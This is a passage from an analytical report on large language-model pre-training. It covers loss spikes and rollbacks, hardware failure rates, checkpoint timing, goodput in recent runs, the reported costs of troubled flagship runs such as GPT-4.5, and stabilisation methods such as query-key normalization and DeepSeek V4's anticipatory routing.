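The engineers then went back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the trouble spot without a spike, and so did four later attempts that started from step 199,500. But more spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The engineers restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past that stretch only after they rolled back to step 200,000.

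This fits the idea that unusual data mostly sets off spikes in models that are already fragile. If the replays used the same batches, as the team's account suggests, the state saved at step 199,500 must have been fragile, and retraining from step 196,000 produced a slightly different state that could handle those batches.

Forty restarts that each failed after about 20 steps add up to only about 800 discarded steps. But every attempt also meant launching a job across the whole cluster. If each launch took ten minutes, forty of them would have taken almost seven hours. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts in its monitoring software, so that a string of failures at one step would alert an engineer to decide how far to go back.

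### How much training the rollbacks discarded

The table gives an upper bound on the loss. If all 29 rollbacks in phase 1 had been as deep as the deepest, which was 4,217 steps, the team would have discarded 122,293 steps, or 58 percent of the phase's 210,000. For phase 2, the same calculation gives 11 × 3,761 = 41,371 steps, or 17 percent of 240,000.

This is only an upper bound. For the 7B model, the same method gives 951,332 steps, or 86 percent of the run, only because its deepest rollback went back so far.

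Every rollback went back more than 250 steps, which also sets a minimum for the loss. Phase 1 must have lost at least 4,217 + 28 × 250 = 11,217 steps, and phase 2 at least 3,761 + 10 × 250 = 6,261. Rollbacks in the two phases therefore discarded between about 17,000 and 164,000 steps in total, or 4 to 27 percent of all steps either kept in the model or rolled back. If the average rollback went back 1,000 steps, the share would be about 8 percent. The K2 Team gives no total in its account of the runs, but it has released its training logs, from which anyone could calculate one.

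The number of spikes in discarded stretches is a poor guide to this share. In phase 1, those stretches contained 69 percent of all spikes, but the team discarded them because they had spikes, and a spike that recurred in ten replays counted ten times.

Neither bound includes restarts from the latest checkpoint. In mid-training, the shorter stage after pre-training, the flagship ran for 57,000 steps with 3 rollbacks and 30 restarts. The rollbacks discarded at most 3,126 steps, and the restarts may have lost more. If the team still saved every 250 steps and the job stopped at random points in between, the average restart lost 125 steps, and all 30 lost about 3,750, or nearly 7 percent of the stage.

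By comparison, StepFun's run in *Step 3.5 Flash* was almost perfect, with a single spike. However, that count covers only the final training run. It excludes the unrecoverable spikes in StepFun's earlier experiments and any computing lost to them.

### Why larger clusters fail more often

If a job needs N machines at once, and each fails independently once every T days on average, the job fails about once every T/N days, so doubling the number of machines halves the time between failures.

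Llama 3's training averaged one interruption per 2,100 GPU-days, so a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, which implies about one per 1,250 GPU-days. Reflection had a similar rate on recent Nvidia chips. Its job on 6,144 GPUs recovered from 103 interruptions in about 20 days of training, or one per 1,200 GPU-days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer hardware has therefore not obviously made large jobs more reliable, although these counts also include software faults.

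Real failures are spread unevenly across machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of training on 63 Nvidia servers in South Korea. Three of the servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators had to exclude a server. A developer that finds its few bad machines early can do much better than the simple formula predicts. The same project also had a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers in use but not in tests on two to four.

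Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give the broadest breakdown of causes, classifying about 55,000 incidents from three months of training jobs of all sizes. Errors from CUDA, the software layer that runs programs on Nvidia's GPUs, made up 36 percent. Another 10 percent were jobs that hung without an error message. Only 148 incidents, or 0.3 percent, involved a loss or other value that became "not a number", the usual sign of a numerical breakdown.

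That figure excludes loss spikes that fade without becoming incidents, so it doesn't show that spikes are rare. Engineers' responses to spikes are also counted separately, under manual restarts to change the code or data, which made up 17 percent of the total.

Many of those manual restarts were worthwhile because they let ByteDance's engineers keep installing faster versions of their software during training. By the end, two large jobs ran 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast as at the start.

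Hung jobs waste more time per incident than crashes because they produce no error message. In a case from Argonne, a job stopped producing output after logging its 37th step, though the servers still appeared to be working. After 30 minutes, a watchdog program killed the job, and the recovery software replaced one server, chosen by guesswork, and restarted the job. The second attempt ran until its allotted time was up.

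### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let δ be the time for which each save stalls training, M the average time between failures, and τ the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share δ/τ of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and so costs τ/2 of repeated work, or τ/(2M) as a share of the time. The total is

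δ/τ + τ/(2M).

Its derivative with respect to τ is −δ/τ² + 1/(2M). Setting this to zero gives the best interval:

τ = √(2δM).

If a run fails every 3 hours (10,800 seconds) and each save stalls training for 24 seconds, about what Foreman measured for a 20-billion-parameter model, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 24 × 10,800) = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. Saving then takes 3.3 percent of the time and repeated work another 3.3 percent. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because saving twice or half as often would raise the total only from 6.7 to 8.3 percent.

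At the best interval, the share of training time lost to saves and failures is √(2δ/M), where δ is how long each save stalls training and M is the average time between failures, so shorter saves reduce the loss. Foreman's team cut the stall to 5.4 seconds by copying the model to ordinary memory and writing it to disk in the background, which would lower the combined loss to about 3 percent. In their first version, too many machines wrote at once, and the traffic crashed the training job.

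In ByteDance's largest test, on 16,384 GPUs, conventional saving after every step would have cut training speed to 43 percent of normal. The company's engineers instead copied the data when the network was idle. This let them save after every step while losing less than 1 percent of the speed, so the choice of interval between saves hardly matters.

This makes some of the larger published estimates hard to believe. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) estimates that checkpoints take 12 to 43 percent of training time, or $120 million to $430 million for a billion-dollar run. It also states that a cluster of 16,000 chips needs a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. With a failure every three hours or so, that interval is optimal if each save stalls training for about 14 seconds. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then take about 5 percent of training time in total.

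The formula leaves out the time needed to restart the job after a failure. If that time is R, it adds R/M to the overhead, whatever the checkpoint interval. With a failure every three hours, a ten-minute recovery adds 5.6 percent. With one every 18 minutes, as Meta's engineers expect at 100,000 GPUs, it adds 56 percent. The time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work grows with the square root of the failure rate, but the time lost to recovery grows in direct proportion to it. On very large clusters, a developer therefore gains more from recovering faster, or from keeping the healthy machines running, than from adjusting the checkpoint interval.

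The formula also assumes that the newest checkpoint is good. The K2 Team's trouble near step 199,555 shows why developers also keep older ones. The team usually kept one checkpoint from every 5,000 steps longer than the others.

### Goodput in recent runs

*Gemini* (2023) reports a goodput of 97 percent for Google's first Gemini models, up from 85 percent, mainly because jobs recovered faster. Google trained a newer version across several data centres, using groups of 8,960 of its TPU chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4 percent of that run computing.

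When some of the chips failed, training continued on the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the older method of waiting for replacements. The job then ran at about 97 percent of normal speed until the failed chips returned. About half of the lost time came from these adjustments and half from rare cases in which the method failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares the two runs and notes that the 97 percent figure came from a smaller system. Google's recovery methods improved, but the larger system still lost more time.

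ByteDance reached goodput of up to 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Its software, ByteRobust, removes a whole group of suspect machines before restarting, rather than trying to find the exact one at fault. The group is often eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty, and ByteRobust replaces them with spares that have already passed their checks. ByteDance's mixture-of-experts job had somewhat lower goodput than its conventional one because the newer design needed more custom code, which led to more restarts and rollbacks.

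| Training job | Size | Goodput or closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini models, in *Gemini* | Google's largest job at the time | 97% |
| ByteDance, in Wan and colleagues | 9,600 GPUs | up to 97% |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% |
| Later version, in *Gemini 2.5* | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% |
| Reflection's last 3.4 days, in *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 GPUs | 92.3% |
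| Reflection's whole pre-training run, in the same report | 6,144 GPUs | 77.0% |

The definitions differ slightly. Reflection counts only steps that ended up in the final model, while Google's 93.4 percent is time spent computing, which could include steps Google later discarded.

Reflection gives the fullest account of lost time, covering the training of its first open model. The run lasted 21.9 days, but the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them. Training that it kept took up about 16.9 days, so failures wasted around 3.3 days, or a sixth of the time available for training. Those failures used up nearly half a million GPU-hours.

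The loss averages about 47 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries, although the median recovery had the job training again in less than ten. Repeated steps explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably came from a few long outages, since power failures took down the entire fleet several times. In other cases, network cards failed without raising an error, and the job hung until a timeout. Expired login credentials also crashed the run.

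Most of this loss was avoidable. For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the job with all the fixes it had collected, including better hardware checks and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent.

Goodput also left out the large loss from running slowly after each restart. The job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. At steady speed, the GPUs delivered 21 percent of their theoretical maximum, but the average over the whole run was 18 percent. Reflection attributes the difference, about a seventh of the output, to these slow restarts. Including the time lost outright, the run did only about 72 percent of the training that an uninterrupted job could have done in the same 20 days.

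Other developers may have lost speed in the same way without reporting it. For example, Google's figure for the time its chips spent computing would not show whether the chips were running slowly.

### Faults that corrupt the arithmetic

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. The training steps this corrupts still count towards goodput unless someone notices and discards them. Google expected such events to affect training of the first Gemini models every week or two. At that rate, a run as long as Llama 3's would have four to eight.

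One faulty chip can affect the whole model, because all the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. The symptoms, such as a sudden spike or a loss that turns into "not a number", look the same as those of bad data or a programming error. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one set of faulty machines, and that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of such faults. ByteDance's software resolved CUDA errors in 93 seconds on average, but "not a number" failures took 71 minutes.

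Google's remedy was to make training fully repeatable, so that if the same calculation gives different answers on two machines, one of them is faulty. The company also tests idle machines and keeps spares running. Even so, *Gemini 2.5* reports that in earlier large runs it could take many hours to find the source of an error, after which engineers had to replay many steps that might have been corrupt. If each event in a run like Llama 3's used up eight hours of the entire cluster's time, the total would be 2 to 5 percent of the run.

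The harm from an undetected fault depends on where it occurs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares real faulty machines with healthy ones running the same calculations. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) instead inserts errors deliberately, and finds that the effect varies with the position of the wrong bit and the stage of the calculation. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of the initial error is a poor guide to the lasting damage, because some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. Unprotected training diverged when faults were frequent enough. Inserting faults helps trace the damage they cause, but it doesn't measure how often a developer's own chips produce errors.

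### Which runs get published

Developers decide which runs to describe and which numbers to put first. Reflection's introduction gives only the 92.3 percent goodput from the end of its run; the 77.0 percent figure appears about 80 pages later. ByteDance's 97 percent is the highest level its jobs reached. The K2 Team, which publishes its logs on principle, has the worst record of spikes among these recent developers, but some of the others may have had similar trouble without reporting it.

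Reported figures can also be biased toward high losses, because researchers who propose a remedy for failures have a reason to quote them. *MeCeFO* (2025), which presents a fault-tolerant training method, opens with a case in which Alibaba lost 31.19 percent of its time to handling failures. Meta's projected goodput of 44 percent at 100,000 GPUs also comes from a paper that proposes a remedy. Measured figures for whole runs, such as Reflection's 77.0 percent, deserve more weight than either kind of headline number.

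Even goodput figures leave out attempts that the developer abandoned. At Argonne, Foreman tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model with three different optimizers, and the attempts failed at steps 5, 9 and 14. The last attempt alone used about 6,100 node-hours, equivalent to running one server for more than eight months. If the laboratory later trains the model successfully, the goodput of that run won't include those hours. Goodput figures also don't count computing as lost when a flagship run finishes without trouble but produces a disappointing model.

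## What did failed or disappointing flagship runs cost?

The best-documented disappointment is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its final training run probably cost around $400 million in computing, and the model came out about eight months later than Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected. The run finished, however, and OpenAI sold the model. Faults slowed the training, but weak data, high running costs and better returns elsewhere seem to have contributed more to the disappointment.

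The evidence on other flagship models is weaker. Developers have said little about their own difficulties, journalists have relied on anonymous sources to report some cases, and several well-known stories are only rumours.

### Arrakis

OpenAI's first reported setback after ChatGPT was a model codenamed Arrakis. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers started work on it in late 2022, hoping it would run the chatbot more cheaply than GPT-4. By mid-2023, the company had given up on launching it. Meyer (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Arrakis had fallen short of expectations.

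The Wall Street Journal later reported that Arrakis was also a test of a new design for Orion, the model that OpenAI intended to become GPT-5 (Seetharaman, 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*). The test run went slowly, which suggested that a larger one would take far too long and cost far too much. The two accounts are not fully consistent, since Seetharaman says the run started in mid-2023, about when Victor and Holmes say OpenAI dropped the launch.

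Neither account gives a cost or mentions spikes or divergence. The problem seems to have been a slow design, and OpenAI discovered it before committing to the full-size run.

### What GPT-4.5 cost

Orion eventually became GPT-4.5. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI did a couple of smaller training runs in early 2024 to build confidence, began the large one in May, and expected it to last until November.

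Half a billion dollars, the figure most often cited for Orion, is an estimate of what the computing for any six-month training run can cost. It comes from an article whose opening OODAloop reprinted. Some summaries present it as the price of each Orion run, which the article doesn't claim.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated the cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting chips. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the duration at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

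63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $391 million.

Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of Epoch's uncertainty. If the three errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 80 percent chance that the true cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

In an earlier article, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch used a lower figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but as an illustration. In a footnote, Epoch says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million.

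All these estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's staff have said they also did several very large trial runs beforehand, and nobody outside the company knows what those cost. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) reports a higher figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that training a model of GPT-5's size or larger could cost as much as $1 billion.

The large run itself can't have caused much of the delay. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024, but OpenAI didn't start the run until that May, too late to meet that date. Epoch thinks the run probably ended in September, two months earlier than OpenAI had reportedly planned. Most of the lost time therefore came before the run, when OpenAI was revising the design after Arrakis and looking for better data, or between the end of pre-training and the release.

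### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

In 2025, OpenAI published a recorded discussion between Altman and some of the people who trained GPT-4.5. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes them as saying that the project began about two years earlier and that they almost always launch a run with many issues unresolved.

This run needed more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters could provide, so the engineers spread it over several and had to change much of the software. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the operation was at the edge of what the team could keep up with. At one point, the team's status tracker forecast that training would take two years. The forecast fell as the engineers fixed the worst problems during the run.

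One especially hard bug to find was an error in torch.sum, a standard routine for adding up numbers. OpenAI mostly used its own optimised code, but its software fell back on torch.sum in rare cases. The job crashed only once every hundred or thousand steps, which staff said would have been easy to dismiss. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, says the bug silently produced wrong results that took a lot of work to isolate. OpenAI has not said how much training the bug spoiled, if any.

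These faults are the best-documented part of this history because the people who dealt with them described them. They made training slow and laborious, but they don't explain why the finished model disappointed, since the engineers found and fixed the main ones.

Poor data is a better explanation for that. Seetharaman's sources said that during the large run, researchers discovered a problem that hadn't shown up in the smaller runs. The data was less varied than they had thought, which could limit how much the model learned. OpenAI had already spent too much time and money to start again, so the researchers looked for more varied data and added it during training. It isn't clear whether this helped. The recorded discussion gives some support to this account, because OpenAI's staff said that computing had been their main constraint up to GPT-4, but that data became the constraint in some respects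 with GPT-4.5.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, relaying a report in The Information, said that changes to pre-training that worked on smaller models worked less well on larger ones. If this and the account of the data are right, GPT-4.5 is a strong example of the cost of unpredictability, even though nobody has reported that its loss diverged. A developer that could have seen either problem in a small run would have changed its plans before spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

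Even so, GPT-4.5 was better than its predecessors in some ways. OpenAI reported that it answered 62.5 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. Altman said people liked the new model much more than the company had expected.

But GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and was unsure whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term. It was also weak at coding, the market that mattered most. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. Smoother training would have delivered GPT-4.5 sooner and more cheaply, but the model would still have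 been expensive to run and weak at coding.

The name has added to the impression of failure. Two former employees told Kahn that Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5. But OpenAI's staff said in the recorded discussion that each whole number stands for roughly 100 times more computing, and that this run aimed for ten times more, which makes 4.5 the right label. When Kahn asked whether the company had failed to make a model good enough to be called GPT-5, a spokesperson replied only that it was still improving both its GPT models and its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

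### OpenAI's long gap between base models

In November 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis made a claim that seemed to describe a much longer series of failures. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's leading researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed" as a new frontier model. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

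OpenAI did complete GPT-4.5, so the claim holds only if that model doesn't count as successful or broadly deployed. GPT-5 reached a huge number of users in August 2025, but Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, so it may not count as full-scale. The claim could therefore be true even if OpenAI abandoned no runs in those 18 months. Patel and colleagues identify no failed run and give no source for the claim, which they made in passing to show how well Google's chips had done by comparison.

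Other reports from the same month do suggest that OpenAI was having trouble. The Information wrote that the company had recently struggled with pre-training. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs from pre-training. Neither report identifies the bugs or gives their cost.

Epoch's explanation for the gap doesn't involve a failed run. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. New methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer using these methods could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what previously took $200 million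 of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments.

A shortage of chips supports the same conclusion. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have occupied around half of them for three months. He told Transformer that this would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

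These explanations are compatible with the reports of trouble. If bugs and poor data made OpenAI's large runs less productive, they also made post-training a better use of the computing. The public evidence can't separate the two effects. But the economic explanation has better evidence, because the other leading developers also put their effort into reasoning models at the time, and they're unlikely to have all had the same bugs.

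The gap ended on April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* puts the gap at 14 months, counting from GPT-4.5. This time, the new model was practical to run. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that it responded as quickly as GPT-5.4 and needed fewer tokens for its answers. But computing power was still scarce. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had decided a few weeks before the release to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips for Spud.

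### Rumours about Llama 4, Gemini 2 Pro and GPT-4

The three stories that best fit the idea of a silent failure have the weakest evidence. They all come from Dwarkesh Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which introduces them with words such as "rumor" and "apparently". The post gives no costs or dates and quotes no reply from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

The rumour about Llama 4 is that its results were weak because its routing leaked information from later tokens. Many people did find the model disappointing, but the cause could have been something else. Epoch notes that Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best rival models. It also observes that the models with the most training compute were often not the strongest in this period, so a large run can produce a weak result without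 a bug.

Gemini 2 Pro supposedly had a related fault. If so, it didn't hold Google back for long. By November 2025, SemiAnalysis considered Gemini 3 one of the two best models in the world, and The Information credited improvements in pre-training.

A rounding bug is rumoured to have slowed GPT-4's original training run. If the bug was real, it wasted time and computing but didn't ruin the model, which was a success. Transformer cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on leaked data, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. At that size, each week of spoiled training would have wasted about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or 7 to 8 percent of the run.

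### Runs that finished but looked like failures

A flagship model can disappoint even if its training goes to plan. Grok 4 probably cost more to train than GPT-4.5, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the publication Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result", since computing power is expensive but easy to buy, while better algorithms are hard to find. Nobody in Transformer's article suggests that the training run was unstable.

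Other models lose their advantage after pre-training. OpenAI published impressive test results for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, but two people told The Information that the gains largely vanished when researchers turned it into a chat model. The Decoder adds that the chat version had too little training on real conversations. Preventing loss spikes would not have fixed that problem.

Developers also sometimes hold back a model that trained well. When Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, many people assumed the run had gone wrong. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that it had gone well, and that Anthropic was using the model to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Customers then got much of the improvement at nearly the old running cost. The article names no source for this, so it is no better established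 than many of the reports of failure. Still, outsiders can't tell from a missing release whether a run failed.

### Money, months and the missing failure rate

| Run | Best evidence of trouble | Likeliest main cause | Known cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Journalists' anonymous sources | Inefficient design | Launch abandoned, cost unknown |
| Orion (GPT-4.5) | OpenAI's own account of the bugs, journalists' sources on the data | Poor data and high running costs | About $390 million for the final run, about 8 months late |
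| OpenAI's runs between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Journalists' sources and an unsourced analyst claim | Better returns from post-training, possibly bugs too | Unknown |
| Llama 4 | Rumour about the cause | Unclear | Unknown |
| Gemini 2 Pro | Rumour | Silent bug, if true | Unknown |
| First GPT-4 run | Rumour | Silent bug, if true | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | Outside assessments | Less efficient methods | About $500 million, but released |
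| o3 as a chat model | Journalists' anonymous sources | Too little conversational training | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | No release, but analysts say it trained well | Commercial choice | None shown |

Only two of these runs have a published cost estimate, and both estimates cover the whole run, which is more than was wasted. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.5 and learned to train across several clusters. According to Weights & Biases, a much smaller team could have retrained GPT-4 with the new system. Even if OpenAI had discarded GPT-4.5, it would probably have lost less than $750 million on the final run.

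OpenAI's delays may have cost it more in lost revenue. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion while OpenAI's position with business customers weakened. A stronger base model might have helped OpenAI keep some of those customers. But Anthropic's lead in coding had several causes, and nobody has worked out how much of its revenue depended on OpenAI's delays.

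The failure rate of flagship runs can't be calculated from these cases because the number of attempts is secret. Five failures would mean a rate of 50 percent if the leading developers had attempted ten runs, and 5 percent if they had attempted a hundred. Journalists also have more reason to write about a setback at OpenAI than about a run that went smoothly, while a developer can hide a failed run completely if nobody outside knew about it.

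The cases overlap as well, since Arrakis, Orion and the late arrival of GPT-5 were largely one troubled project. Many of the articles about them trace back to the same few reports in The Information and the Wall Street Journal. The count also depends on how failure is defined. OpenAI finished the GPT-4.5 run but didn't keep selling the model, so it counts as a failure under some definitions and not others.

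## How are loss spikes prevented, and at what price?

Developers try to prevent loss spikes by limiting a quantity that would otherwise grow out of control, such as the gradient, the attention logits or the signals inside the experts. These limits tend to slow a run by a percent or two, and some improve the finished model. A lower learning rate can also make spikes rarer, but it may slow training much more because the model learns less from each step.

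### Clipping and warmup

Gradient clipping acts on the size of the whole gradient. The training software computes the gradient's norm, ‖g‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold c, the software shrinks the gradient before the optimizer uses it:

g ← (c/‖g‖) g

The K2 Team and StepFun both clipped gradients at a norm of 1, so a gradient with a norm of 5 would shrink to a fifth of its size and keep its direction. *K2-Horizon* reports that clipping took effect on only about 1.5 percent of the flagship's steps in phase 1 and 0.5 percent in phase 2. Clipping can therefore hardly have slowed the run, but the run still had many spikes.

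One reason is that a single threshold can miss a problem in one part of the model. Suppose the whole gradient has a norm of 0.3, and the norm of one layer's gradient jumps from 0.03 to 0.3. The total norm rises only to about 0.42, so clipping does nothing. But if we ignore Adam's averaging of the gradient, Adam with β₂ = 0.95 takes a step about four times the usual size in that layer.

Learning-rate warmup protects the start of a run. Adam becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the curvature (after Adam's own rescaling) passes about 38, so a lower rate allows sharper curvature. The K2 Team started at a ten-thousandth of the peak rate, which allowed curvature 10,000 times as sharp as the peak rate would.

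In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) found a way to track this curvature during training in models with billions of parameters. Loss spikes coincided with surges in curvature, which occurred mostly during warmup, and curvature was higher in deeper networks. They therefore propose starting with some layers switched off and switching them on gradually as the learning rate falls. In their experiments, this reduced instability more than existing methods did, without slowing learning.

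Ordinary warmup sacrifices little training. The K2 Team's 4,500-step warmup had the same total learning rate as 2,250 steps at the peak, so it lost the equivalent of at most 2,250 steps, or 0.5 percent of the run. DeepSeek and StepFun warmed up for only 2,000 steps.

### Limits on attention and output logits

Query-key normalization stops attention logits from exploding. Before the model compares a query q with a key, it divides the query by the typical size of its d entries and multiplies the result by a learned scale γ:

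q̂ = γq / √((1/d) Σ qⱼ²)

Normalization rescales the key in the same way as the query. With γ equal to 1, both vectors have length √d, so their dot product can't exceed d. Attention divides that product by √d, so the largest possible logit is √d. For the common size of 128, that is about 11, far below the 10,000 that Wortsman and colleagues linked to divergence. The learned scales can raise this limit, but growth in the raw queries and keys no longer raises the logits.

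Besides helping to prevent loss spikes, query-key normalization often improves the model. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter model finished with a 2.6 percent lower validation loss when it had query-key normalization. The benefit seems to depend on the learning rate. *SimpleGPT* (2026) reports that normalization helped a 1-billion-parameter model only slightly at a rate of 0.0002, but more at 0.002.

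An alternative, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key weights after a logit passes a threshold. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao et al., 2026) compared it with query-key normalization on models with 400 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The normalized model had a lower training loss throughout and averaged 46.3 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 44.8 percent for the clipped model. At a deliberately excessive learning rate of 0.02, the clipped model diverged at step 884, while the normalized model kept learning.

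These models save memory by storing compressed attention keys. This seemed to rule out normalization, which needs the full keys. Han and colleagues made normalization possible by storing one extra number per token for each group of keys. In a test of a single layer, this slowed text generation by 1.4 percent on average. A small slowdown in text generation can matter more than one in training, since a developer pays for it whenever customers use the model.

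The z-loss acts on the output logits, whose drift can turn harmless rounding into a late divergence. It adds a penalty to the usual loss L:

L + λ(ln Z)², where Z = Σ exp(zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, and λ is usually 0.0001. If ln Z is 5, the penalty is 0.0025, which is negligible. If every logit drifts up by 200, the penalty grows to about 4.2, several times the K2 flagship's usual loss of about 0.9, so training pushes the logits back down.

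Chen and colleagues tested the z-loss and two alternatives on their 28-million-parameter models. One alternative subtracts the average drift after every step, and the other replaces Adam in the final layer with a simpler optimizer that causes no drift. All three prevented the late divergence in each of five runs. But in a repeat of the test on larger models at the highest learning rate, every version that kept Adam in the final layer failed, even those that used the z-loss. The z-loss adds little overhead, while computing the final layer in 32-bit numbers is slower and doubles the memory for what is often the largest block of intermediate results in training.

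### Automatic loss monitors

A monitor can limit how much training a loss spike spoils, though it usually can't prevent the spike. Every 30 minutes, the K2 Team's software checked the last 35 minutes of training. If it found ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2, it relaunched the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. If training met only a looser test, the software alerted the engineers but didn't relaunch the run.

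Such a monitor uses little compute, but a run that fails just after a check can waste almost half an hour before the next check. The engineers also have to choose new thresholds whenever the usual loss changes, such as after a change of data. Because the monitor checks only the loss, it would miss the growing expert outputs that StepFun found.

StepFun monitors those outputs directly. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, collecting the measurements the obvious way would have added several seconds to every training step, roughly doubling its length. Sending them to a separate server cut the delay to about a tenth of a second. If a normal step takes five seconds, that delay makes the run about 2 percent longer.

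### How DeepSeek stabilised V4

DeepSeek trained two V4 models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens each. Its engineers first responded to loss spikes by rolling back. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this restored training only until the spikes returned. The engineers then made two changes aimed at the routing and the outliers, which seemed to reinforce each other.

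With one change, anticipatory routing, the model processes the text at step t with its current parameters, θₜ, but sends each token to experts chosen using older parameters, θₜ₋Δₜ. Keeping two versions of such a large model in use would take a lot of extra resources, so DeepSeek's software fetches the data for step t at step t − Δt, works out the routing with the parameters at that point, and stores the choices until step t. This may help because a bad update can no longer change the signals and the routing at the same time.

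The early routing calculation adds about 20 percent to the time for each step. DeepSeek doesn't leave it on, however. When its software detects a spike, it rolls the run back a short way, switches anticipatory routing on for a while, and then returns to normal training. If the method is active for 5 percent of steps, the run takes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 1.01

times as long, an overhead of 1 percent. On a 100-day run, that is one extra day, compared with 20 if the method were always on. DeepSeek calls its actual overhead negligible.

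For the larger model, 1 percent of the run is about 3,500 steps. Anticipatory routing with that much overhead would break even if it saved 3,500 steps of training from being discarded, far fewer than the 17,000 or more that the K2 Team lost to rollbacks.

The other change, SwiGLU clamping, was active throughout training. SwiGLU is the part of an expert that multiplies two signals, a linear part and a gate. DeepSeek limits the linear part to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10. Their product therefore can't exceed about 100 in size, whereas two unclamped signals of 100 would give 10,000.

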